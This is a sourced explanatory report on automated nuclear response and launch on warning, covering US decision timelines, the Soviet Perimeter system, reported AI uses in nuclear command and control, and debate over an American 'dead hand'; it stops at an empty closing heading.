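# Automated nuclear response systems, crisis instability and the prospects for arms-control limits

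## What are automated nuclear response and launch on warning?

An automated nuclear response system, once people have switched it on, can issue or pass on an order to launch nuclear weapons when set conditions are met, with reduced or no human decision-making. Launch on warning means firing in retaliation after sensors report incoming missiles but before any have landed. Both ideas date from the Cold War, when American and Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack could destroy their missiles, or kill the leaders able to order a launch, before their country could retaliate. Both are being discussed again as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) to detect attacks and advise commanders.

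People often confuse launch on warning with automated nuclear response. Launch on warning is a posture in which a state is prepared to fire when it receives warning of an attack, and a state can adopt it with a person involved at every step. An automated response system is a mechanism, and its builders can set it to wait for something other than a warning, such as nuclear explosions on their own territory.

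Automated nuclear response and launch on warning both depend on a state's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3: the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which it detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. Some estimates put the American NC3 at 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork that grew over decades under an "always/never" rule: an order from the president must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one. Other states define NC3 differently. In China the term refers mainly to software for command and control, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial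 Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, and most NC3 systems remain opaque to outsiders. The timings given below are for the United States.

### From sensor to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a former missile launch officer, gives a detailed public timeline of a hypothetical Russian missile's flight to the United States and the American reaction to it.

About one minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust and send the data to several warning centres at once. Two military commands assess the data: NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear force. By minute four, they must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. If they report medium or high confidence, the president joins an emergency conference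 between minutes four and nine, with whichever advisers can be reached. STRATCOM's commander then has roughly a minute to describe the threat, explain the possible responses and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and recommend a response.

Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15, providing the second confirmation that American procedure requires. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by Congress, explains that a warning counts as a viable threat only when two independent sources relying on different physical principles confirm it. Analysts also consider whether an attack is plausible given world politics, and many conferences never reach the president. On Blair's timeline, however, the president hears the options before radar has confirmed anything. The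 standard for warning of regional attacks is looser. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, a close reading of a redacted STRATCOM document, describes a doctrine that accepts possible false warnings in exchange for time to alert.

The president has until about minute 17 to think. Any senior advisers on the line, such as the defence secretary, speak only if the president asks them to. The president then names an option to the Pentagon's command centre and proves their identity with a code. By minute 20 the centre has sent an order half the length of a tweet, containing the launch time, the chosen option and the codes that unlock the missiles. (Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.) Crews in submarines, bombers and underground launch centres check the order against authentication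 codes they hold. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes how crews in the older Minuteman II system heard an alarm and a coded message over loudspeakers, then unlocked a small red safe.

By minute 22, the crews of the silo-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) have set the targets and sent the launch signal. The missiles launch over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

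A missile launched from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time an ICBM needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The right-hand column below shows the time left after subtracting Blair's minutes from a 15-minute flight.

| Step | Complete by minute | Minutes left, missile from Russia | Minutes left, missile from a nearby submarine |
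|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 26–29 | 14 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 23–26 | 11 |
| President joins the conference | 9 | 18–21 | 6 |
| STRATCOM's commander finishes the briefing | 10 | 17–20 | 5 |
| Radars confirm the attack | 15 | 12–15 | 0 |
| President decides | 17 | 10–13 | after impact |
| Command centre sends the order | 20 | 7–10 | after impact |
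| ICBM crews authenticate it and signal launch | 22 | 5–8 | after impact |
| Last ICBM leaves its silo | 27 | 0–3 | after impact |

The times in the submarine column are only arithmetic, and in a real attack from the sea some steps would come sooner because coastal radars can detect submarine-launched missiles, as the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* notes. Still, Blair's process needs about five minutes between the president's decision and the first ICBM launch. If the incoming missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, the president would have to decide as soon as the briefing ended, and most of the ICBMs would not have launched when the warheads hit. *How to Increase Nuclear Crisis Stability* (2023), an opinion article in The Defense Post, gives even less time, with as little as five to ten minutes' warning of a submarine attack. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory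 SLBMs*, calculated that submarine missiles flown on a flattened path could arrive in about the time that ICBMs need to launch.

Analysts disagree about how long the president would have to decide, even against a missile from Russia. Blair's timeline allows seven minutes between the briefing and the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports estimates of less than ten minutes. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite a maximum of twelve, while Lewis, writing alone, gives two or three at best. The flight time is about the same in all of them, so the differences must come mostly from the time each allows for assessing the warning and launching the missiles.

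Chambers and colleagues dispute the idea that an alarm starts a fixed sequence that ends in launch. They say officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, launch is never the default, and a president can take as long as he or she likes. That is surely the better description of most nuclear crises. But they concede that in a massive attack on the silos, a president who wanted to use the ICBMs would have only a limited number of minutes, and launch on warning exists for this case.

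### Firing early, waiting and delegating

Early radars gave American commanders fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack, and satellites made launch on warning more practical in the early 1970s, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified US documents. *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts that improved Soviet missiles made American ICBMs easier to destroy, so the United States put its ICBMs on high alert and shortened the process for deciding whether to launch them. Bombers can take off and relocate, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find, so neither puts a president under the same pressure to decide quickly as missiles in fixed silos.

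The terms for this option are used inconsistently. Official American documents tend to use "launch under attack", which Lewis defines as firing ICBMs after Russian missiles have taken off and before they destroy their targets. By that definition, it is the same as launch on warning. Yet the National Security Archive (2019) lists the two as separate postures, both of which entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Chambers and colleagues treat them as a single option and replace both terms with "employ before destruction". The Canadian Pugwash Group, which wants states to give the option up, once proposed separate labels for successive periods after a warning. It then admitted that non-military writers usually say "launch on warning" for what its scheme would call launch under attack. Because the terms overlap, a government that renounces one of them may be giving up very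 little.

Riding out an attack means waiting until warheads have landed before deciding whether to retaliate. The United States keeps the option of firing earlier, called launch under attack, but the Biden administration's 2022 policies confirmed that presidents need not rely on it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. A state can wait without losing its ability to retaliate only if it has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example.

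Such forces are the usual foundation of crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first during a crisis. Two rivals with well-hidden submarines have it because neither could escape retaliation by striking first. Arms-race stability is the absence of an incentive to build up a nuclear force. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) sketches a case in which it would weaken. One state shows that its drone swarms can hunt down mobile missile launchers, and a rival responds by putting more warheads on missiles ready to launch on warning.

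Predelegation gives subordinates advance authority to launch under stated conditions, for instance if the leadership is dead or out of contact. It concerns who may give the order, so a state can combine it with either firing on warning or waiting. Chambers and colleagues say that an American president could delegate the power to launch "in theory", but that under the system the president is expected to approve each specific strike. The Defense Post article claims that the short warning of a submarine attack forces a president to predelegate authority over silo missiles. This is true only if the president is determined to fire them before they are hit rather than ride out the attack.

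### Degrees of automation

Automation can enter the path at any point. At the low end, machines only detect an attack, as they already do: infrared sensors find the rocket exhaust, and computers predict where the warheads will fall. A machine could also take over assessment from the warning team, which assigns the level of confidence at minute four, or recommend a response, as the STRATCOM commander does at minute nine.

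Decision support is software that assesses information or proposes options while a person formally decides. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues reported that the US Air Force was leading work on such a tool for the president, after a policy review called for better display and analysis of information. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon has gone further for conventional battle, planning AI software that offers commanders a menu of possible actions.

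Past this point, the machine gives the launch order. It may launch unless a person stops it in time, or it may launch without any human input. Cortino and Murphy's definition of "autonomous" command and control, a system that executes operations without human input, describes the latter. A person can refuse a launch whether the machine only recommends it or will launch unless stopped, but the outcomes differ if nobody responds. If the president fails to decide or communications fail, the missiles stay in their silos when the machine can only recommend a launch, but are fired when it is set to launch unless stopped.

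Officials usually describe these arrangements by the person's role. A human "in the loop" must act before a launch can happen, while a human "on the loop" supervises the system and can intervene. States have not agreed on more specific requirements for human control.

How much a state automates its nuclear response and when it is prepared to fire are separate choices. The United States keeps the option to launch on warning, with officers and the president in the decision process. The Soviet Perimeter system, which Brown and Lewis call semi-automatic, was meant to ensure retaliation even after American missiles had struck. A state could also build a system that launched on warning without human involvement. That combination would have the fewest safeguards against a false alarm, because no person would check the warning and the system would launch before any explosion confirmed it.

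### Written rules, learned patterns and language models

Automation does not require AI in the current sense. In a rule-based system, people write every rule, such as sounding the alarm if a satellite and a radar both report a missile. Engineers can read the rules and trace why the system acted as it did, but the rules may be bad or a sensor may supply false data.

Developers train a machine-learning model on examples, and it picks out statistical patterns that nobody wrote down, which makes its conclusions harder to trace. Su and colleagues write that discussion of AI within NC3 centres on strategic warning, targeting and decision support. A learned model might sort satellite images or radar tracks, but real nuclear crises are few, so developers would have to rely heavily on simulated attacks to train it.

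Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on huge quantities of text to generate text. They would be used mainly at the advisory stage, to summarise intelligence or draft options. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes them from computer vision models, which interpret images, and from AI agents, which can act across networks with little or no human direction. He adds that a language model used far outside the nuclear system can shape an assessment that later reaches the people planning a nuclear response, sometimes without their knowing that a model was involved.

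A machine would not need a language model to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Sensors, a radio link and a short list of written conditions would be enough. The Soviet leadership approved development of the Perimeter system in 1974 and deployed it in 1985, long before language models existed.

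## Which automated nuclear systems have been built, and what do they leave to people?

On the public record, no state has come closer to an automated nuclear response than the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand. The better evidence suggests that Perimeter was a backup channel for launch orders. Popular accounts instead describe a computer that would have destroyed the United States after everyone in the Kremlin was dead. Leaders had to switch Perimeter on, and officers in a bunker probably had to make the last decision, though the men who designed and ran Soviet missile systems contradict one another about the officers' role.

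### How Perimeter would pass on a launch order

Perimeter solved a problem with the Soviet plan to ride out a nuclear attack before retaliating, which was that missiles could survive with nobody able to order their launch. The United States might have brought this about by killing the Soviet leadership and cutting its communications. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that in the second half of the 1960s a Soviet commission recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating. Officials considered launch on warning but rejected it. Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and would have detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision, and American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos.

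Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the launch procedure largely from a book by Valery Yarynich. Yarynich was the Soviet colonel whose superiors gave him the job of perfecting Perimeter when the project was in trouble, as West Hawaii Today (2012) recounted. The reconstruction is therefore close to a first-hand description of the system that went into service:

1. In peacetime the missile force physically cannot carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system raises an alarm, an officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call, which probably has to include the national leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from their briefcase terminals, and this makes it possible to transmit a launch order.
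2. The General Staff then waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on its own territory. If the leaders are still alive, they decide whether to retaliate, and they can decide not to.
3. The preliminary command also gives a reserve command post conditional authority to launch. Its crew must establish that nuclear weapons have exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
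4. The reserve post can then fire command rockets, which broadcast the launch order directly to individual missile silos and bypass every headquarters in between.

The preliminary command does not fire any weapons, so leaders could send it on an uncertain alarm and then wait. Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it is not especially high. Leaders therefore need not rush to launch, but it is less reassuring that the reserve post receives its conditional authority as soon as they send the command.

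IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes a more automated version, in which the equipment runs the checks. Once switched on, the system looks for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and, if it detects one, tests whether any links to the General Staff still work. If they do and 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down. If no links work, it transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker. These conditions match Podvig's, but the timings are a rough guide at best, because they come from a popular article that calls them only likely.

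Both accounts leave the last step to a person, but Podvig writes that the reserve crew's degree of autonomy is unknown. Officers who could weigh the situation and refuse to fire would be a real check on a mistake. That check would mostly disappear if they had standing orders to fire once the conditions were met, even though a human would still formally make the decision.

Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, identifies the rockets as the 15A11, a modified UR-100 ICBM carrying powerful transmitters whose signals would reach submarines as well as silos. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in a 1992 interview that the rockets' own silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, against a little over 100 for ordinary Soviet missile silos. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) recorded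 the interview for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. West Hawaii Today gives the date of deployment as 1985, while Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry's website, gives 1986.

Soviet designers wanted the wider command system to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Gennady Khromov told Podvig this in a 2002 interview. His account is decent evidence of what the designers intended, but outsiders cannot check what they achieved.

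### Was there ever a version without people?

Soviet engineers considered two ways of launching the command rockets (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). People could launch them by hand, or sensors could launch them after detecting the light, seismic shock, radiation or change in air pressure from a nuclear strike. The dispute over whether Perimeter was ever fully automatic is about whether the Soviet Union deployed the sensor trigger.

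| Who | What they were in a position to know | Their account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, interviewed in 1992 | He was responsible for the rocket forces' control systems | It is in place, but stays off until a crisis; once on, nobody needs to push a button |
| Viktor Surikov, interviewed in 1993 | He was deputy director of a missile research institute, and says he and his subordinates designed the trigger | The military leadership rejected the design, which "was never realized" |
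| Andrian Danilevich, retired colonel-general | He was a senior officer during the period | The Soviets explored such systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped |
| Podvig, writing in 2025 | He has studied Soviet documents | Officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but the system never operated in it |

Korobushin and Surikov cannot both be right about the automatic trigger. Hines and colleagues wrote up both conversations from notes, so they may not have recorded either man's words exactly. Surikov, the designer, said that his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry both approved the design. He said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who was probably chief of the General Staff by then, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general. Surikov named that general as Korobushin, who is also the main witness for the trigger.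 Korobushin may have been describing real rockets with a trigger that existed only on paper, or he may have wanted Americans to believe in it.

Soviet engineers most likely designed a fully automatic version of Perimeter that the military declined to adopt. Surikov, who claimed to have designed the trigger himself, said that his superiors rejected it, and he had nothing obvious to gain by admitting this. Danilevich supports his account, as do Podvig's documents, which describe a proposal to switch on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and notify the adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. The proposal won too little support among Soviet leaders. However, Burr and Savranskaya count several interviewees, including Korobushin, who said that the Soviet Union did deploy the automatic trigger for use in crises. The evidence covers only the Soviet period and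 doesn't rule out a later change of mind.

When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin answered that the system was not on. Even if he was right, this is less of a safeguard than it sounds. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee defence official who took part in the same conversation, said that his department had considered the early 1980s a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night, so by that standard a "crisis" could last for years.

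The witnesses disagree even about the war plan that Perimeter backed up. Korobushin said the main aim was to launch as soon as sensors detected an American attack. Satellites would pick up the missiles about 30 minutes before impact and radars would confirm their course about 14 minutes before, while an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Surikov said knowledgeable leaders preferred to strike first, because they doubted that Soviet forces could absorb an attack and respond. Podvig holds that the plan was to wait for explosions before launching, and that from the early 1980s the Soviet Union worked towards firing while an attack was still under way. Perimeter was close to the centre of Soviet strategy if Podvig is right, but was insurance in case the leaders were too slow if Korobushin is.

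### What is known of Perimeter today

Perimeter still existed in 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that it was on combat duty. Ryabikhin, who reports the interview, adds that the system's characteristics and capabilities are unknown and that most of what circulates about it is rumour in the Western media. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. He was speaking about the command system in general, so the remark is only weak evidence about Perimeter.

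A Russian system called Sirena-M is very likely the replacement for Perimeter's command rockets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons 2023* (2023) lists nine Sirena-M launchers, deployed in 2022, as a "command and control module" among Russia's ICBMs. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), a division at Yurya had recently received Sirena-M, which is based on a modern Russian ICBM and carries no warheads. That it is Perimeter's replacement is an inference from its function, since Perimeter's rockets did the same job. If the inference is correct, Sirena-M would transmit launch orders for whatever survived of the roughly 1,600 warheads that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates are deployed on Russia's land-based and submarine missiles.

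It is not publicly known whether today's Perimeter has an automatic mode. Podvig thinks that Russian procedure may differ in some respects from the Soviet one but that the basic operations have stayed the same. Russia's declared policy, however, has changed. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine mentions using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a mass launch of air and space weapons. Podvig takes this as a clear sign that launch on warning is possible, but he does not conclude that Russia prefers it, and he thinks the policy may also be meant to keep an attacker guessing.

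### American backups: rockets, aircraft and delegated authority

The United States faced the same problem and relied more openly on people. The Air Force and Navy had initially built incompatible nuclear communications systems that could reach only their own forces (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020), and the government spent the 1960s trying to connect them.

The Emergency Rocket Communications System, a backup that the Air Force retired in 1991, closely resembled Perimeter's rockets. A few missiles carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. A crew would record a coded message into the transmitter and launch the missile, which would broadcast the message as it flew. Unlike in Perimeter, sensors played no part in the decision to launch the rocket. The message went to bomber and missile crews, who had to authenticate it and act on it, whereas Perimeter's rockets could send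 a launch command straight to a silo.

Airborne command posts were the other main backup. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept a plane known as Looking Glass in the air around the clock, with a general on board. Its crew could fire Minuteman missiles by radio if an attack had destroyed the underground launch centres. Navy E-6B aircraft later took over the role. Americans meant the planes for retaliation, but Korobushin, a senior Soviet officer, cited American "flying command centers" as evidence that Washington was preparing to strike first. He said that they used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands, though he seems to have confused the planes with the rockets, which did carry recorded messages. He added that in 1977 the Soviet Union developed "a similar but better system".

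The planes and rockets would not have helped if everyone with authority to order a launch was dead. Predelegation addressed that problem. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that President Eisenhower approved instructions in the late 1950s allowing certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations kept versions of the arrangement. Whether any such authority exists now is not public.

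If Podvig is right about Perimeter, it differed less from the American system than the name Dead Hand suggests. The preliminary command was a form of predelegation. Soviet leaders would have given it during an alarm instead of leaving it in force in peacetime, and it would have taken effect only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. In that respect Perimeter was more cautious than the American system, in which a commander with standing authority would have had to judge for himself whether the president was out of reach.

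### Where AI has entered NC3

"AI in NC3" can refer to very different things because NC3 includes many separate systems. It could mean a program that protects one of those systems from hackers or a program that would advise a president to launch.

The United States has disclosed the most, though what it has disclosed is fairly modest. Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. They say the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it has used AI in recent military operations, including to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They add that nuclear work has not stopped, and give cybersecurity for NC3 as an example. This is two well-informed analysts' judgement about priorities, and classified programmes could complicate it.

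Official statements suggest something more ambitious. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making", subordinate to human authority. Shanahan, who quotes this testimony, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he expects AI to enter NC3 systems over the next decade. The two statements are consistent only if Cotton meant software used around the nuclear command system, not inside it. Shanahan's statement also seems to conflict with the cybersecurity work, unless protecting an NC3 network does not count as integrating AI into it.

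In Schneider's interview *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control at the State Department, argues that AI has to be "throughout" nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) because it will greatly improve early warning and detection. He would not extend it to the decision to use nuclear weapons, where American policy since 2022 has required a human in the loop. His remarks are a recommendation, not evidence that the warning system already uses AI.

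*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives a longer list of American applications. It includes diagnostics for the terminals that connect bomber crews to the nuclear command network, management of the warhead stockpile, and the use of OpenAI models at the national laboratories. Saalman describes these as areas in which AI "may have been and are being" integrated, so the list mixes documented projects with likely ones. Most of them are also not directly involved in the steps between a warning and a launch. Software that predicts when a terminal will break down is important, for example, but it does not detect attacks.

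The most alarming claims rest on inference. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the Pentagon is bringing AI into "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. Its main evidence is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were correct. The contract shows that the Air Force is buying prediction software, but not that the output reaches anyone in the nuclear chain of command. Shanahan worries that it could get there without anybody noticing.

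The firmest evidence about Russia concerns older forms of automation, none of which requires modern AI. Ryabikhin lists "maximum automation" of warning messages among the principles behind the country's early-warning system. Designers of the satellite network originally planned a visual channel so that an operator could help judge an alarm, but they later removed it. They argued that top specialists had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who recognised a false alarm in 1983, checked for visual confirmation before reaching his conclusion. Ryabikhin also describes a new generation of command equipment, due for introduction after 2016, that would send orders directly to missile launchers and could retarget some missiles in flight.

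Ryabikhin repeats a claim, which he calls unconfirmed, that AI software forms the core of Perimeter. The claim deserves very little weight because he does not attribute it to any official, and a system that went on duty in the mid-1980s could hardly have started with anything like today's machine learning. If the claim has any basis, it may refer to a set of written rules like those IEEE Spectrum describes, or to an undocumented upgrade.

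### China's move towards launch on warning

China's posture is changing more than any other state's, and its warning system matters more here than its AI. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first. A November 2025 white paper repeated the pledge and described efforts to build up strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. Saalman notes that this description is more specific than those in earlier official documents, although most of what outsiders know about Chinese NC3 still comes from secondary sources.

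Those sources describe much of what launch on warning would need. A 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, found that in a nuclear campaign orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, skipping the joint commands. Saalman also quotes the report's list of new sensors, which includes over-the-horizon radars and early-warning satellites, but she calls their development alleged. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress have gone further since the early 2020s, describing a Chinese posture called "early warning counterstrike" that closely resembles launch on warning.

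The Pentagon's assessment comes from a rival with its own interests, but it fits what China says it is building. A state that planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack would have less need to combine early warning with rapid response. But better sensors could also help China move mobile missiles or protect its leaders, and the white paper does not commit it to firing before warheads land. Launch on warning would be compatible with China's no-first-use pledge if the warning was correct, but launching on a false warning would break the pledge by accident.

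This system may already use AI. Saalman's survey, which draws heavily on technical, media and industry reports, lists Chinese radars and early-warning platforms among the equipment in which AI supports decision-making and situational awareness. She is more tentative about the command structure, writing that AI "would ostensibly" help the rocket force sift data and pass on timely analysis. The use of AI in individual sensors is therefore plausible and partly reported, but its use to assess an attack on China or recommend a response remains conjecture.

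## Why would a state want to automate its nuclear response?

A government might automate nuclear retaliation for assurance or for commitment. Assurance means the country could still retaliate after an enemy had killed everyone entitled to order it. Commitment means making a threat the country cannot take back, in the hope of convincing enemies who doubt that it would dare to retaliate.

### Assurance: retaliation without the leaders

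An attacker gains from killing a country's leaders only if their deaths would stop or weaken retaliation. If the launch order would go out anyway, the attacker gains little and loses the people who might have agreed to end the war. A backup such as Perimeter should therefore make an attack on the leadership less tempting.

Automation could also make the country's own leaders more patient. A leader who may be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to act on an uncertain warning, because he may not get another chance. If retaliation no longer depends on his survival, he can wait and see whether the warning is real. In the Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), Soviet insiders say this was Perimeter's purpose. In a passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov say that the Soviets built the system to deter themselves.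 Zheleznyakov says it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". Depp and Scharre (2024) oppose such systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, but accept that Perimeter could in theory have given Soviet leaders more time to deliberate.

This is the best argument for a dead hand, because it could make a false alarm less dangerous. However, Perimeter could carry an order to the missiles but not protect them. A leader who expected to lose most of his silos would still feel pressure to fire early, even if he was certain the surviving missiles would get their orders. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov also described the system's purpose, which isn't evidence that a Soviet leader facing a real alarm would have waited. Korobushin, who said the main Soviet plan was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, doesn't seem to have thought that Perimeter made waiting safe.

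### Commitment: a threat nobody can take back

A nuclear threat against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, as long as the other driver sees this happen.

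*Delegating Destruction*, by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), argues that automating a launch system can make a state's nuclear threat more believable. A state can also delegate authority to officers, publicly stake a leader's reputation on the threat, or put its forces on high alert, but a person must still choose to fire and might not. A computer with instructions to fire would not hold back out of fear of the consequences.

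Some simple algebra shows why the threat might work. Suppose a country would lose V by giving in and D if nuclear weapons hit it. Let p be the chance of a launch if it defies the threat, and q the chance if it gives in. Leaving everything else aside, giving in is the better choice when

(p − q) × D > V

If D is a thousand times V, a gap between p and q of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough, so the target need not be sure that the machine will fire. But a system that might fire by mistake raises q as well as p, and the more prone it is to accidents, the less safety the target gains by giving in.

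In 1960 Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, the "Doomsday Machine". If the United States came under attack, a computer would set off enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth, and nobody could stop it. Kahn was not proposing to build one. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he thought it was absurd to assume, as orthodox opinion then did, that nuclear war would automatically lead to total destruction, and he invented the machine to dramatise the point.

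According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. His Doomsday Machine is as frightening and inexorable as a weapon could be, but nobody controls it. In a passage reproduced on Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* page, he grants that it maximizes the chance that deterrence works but rejects it because a failure would kill too many people too automatically. Control and deterrence also conflict in less extreme machines. An override would let leaders stop a mistaken launch, but an enemy who knew about it would expect the leaders to use it.

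### The proposal for an American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), made the best-known recent case for automation in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They worried about what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but a RAND engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles might also destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them.

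Lowther and McGiffin considered three remedies besides automation. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for instance by moving ICBMs out of silos and onto roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries, to put them under the same time pressure and give them a reason to negotiate. All three had serious drawbacks, so they added a fourth option, a system based on AI. The president would approve responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, choose the appropriate response and direct the launch. They conceded that AI often fails and cannot be trained on real nuclear wars. They said their main concern was that the United States face the problem, whichever remedy it chose.

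Five years later, they described the idea in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would show the president the response, chosen in advance, that best matched the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would step in if they did not.

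Their strongest argument is that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would first attempt the decision in a real attack, with under ten minutes to make it. A choice made calmly beforehand, with good advice, might well be wiser. But manual mode provides nearly all of this benefit, and so would making presidents rehearse. Automatic mode adds only speed and, once the president has announced it, commitment.

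The proposed American dead hand also gives up Perimeter's main attraction. The later article credits Perimeter with letting Soviet leaders ride out a first strike, and claims that the American system would serve a similar purpose. Yet the American system's automatic mode would respond to incoming weapons before any had exploded, so a president who switched it on would have less time to discover a false alarm. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes the original proposal as giving AI control of the launch button. That leaves out the president's part in choosing the responses, but it is fair about the decision that matters most in a false alarm, which is whether an attack is happening.

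O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet* that the new Russian weapons change much less than Lowther and McGiffin suppose. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long distance, so it would give the president more time, although its target would be harder to predict. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could destroy a port but could hardly reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where STRATCOM has its headquarters. O'Brien accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but they could already do so during the Cold War.

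The six-minute figure needs a similar qualification. At Mach 5, the speed Lowther and McGiffin give for hypersonic cruise missiles, a missile covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes. To reach Washington in that time, it would have to be launched from close to the American coast, and it could not reach the missile silos deep in the interior. Such a strike therefore poses a real danger to the leadership, but not to the whole force.

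O'Brien also doubts that the machine would have an accurate picture of events. Lowther and McGiffin had cited AI's success at the board game Go, but the positions of the pieces in Go are always known, whereas an enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and attack satellites and communications once it began. He would spend the money on mobile command posts, backup communications and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. His argument is stronger because these remedies address the threat to the leadership without relying on a machine to judge whether an attack is real.

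### Testing automated threats on MPs and the public

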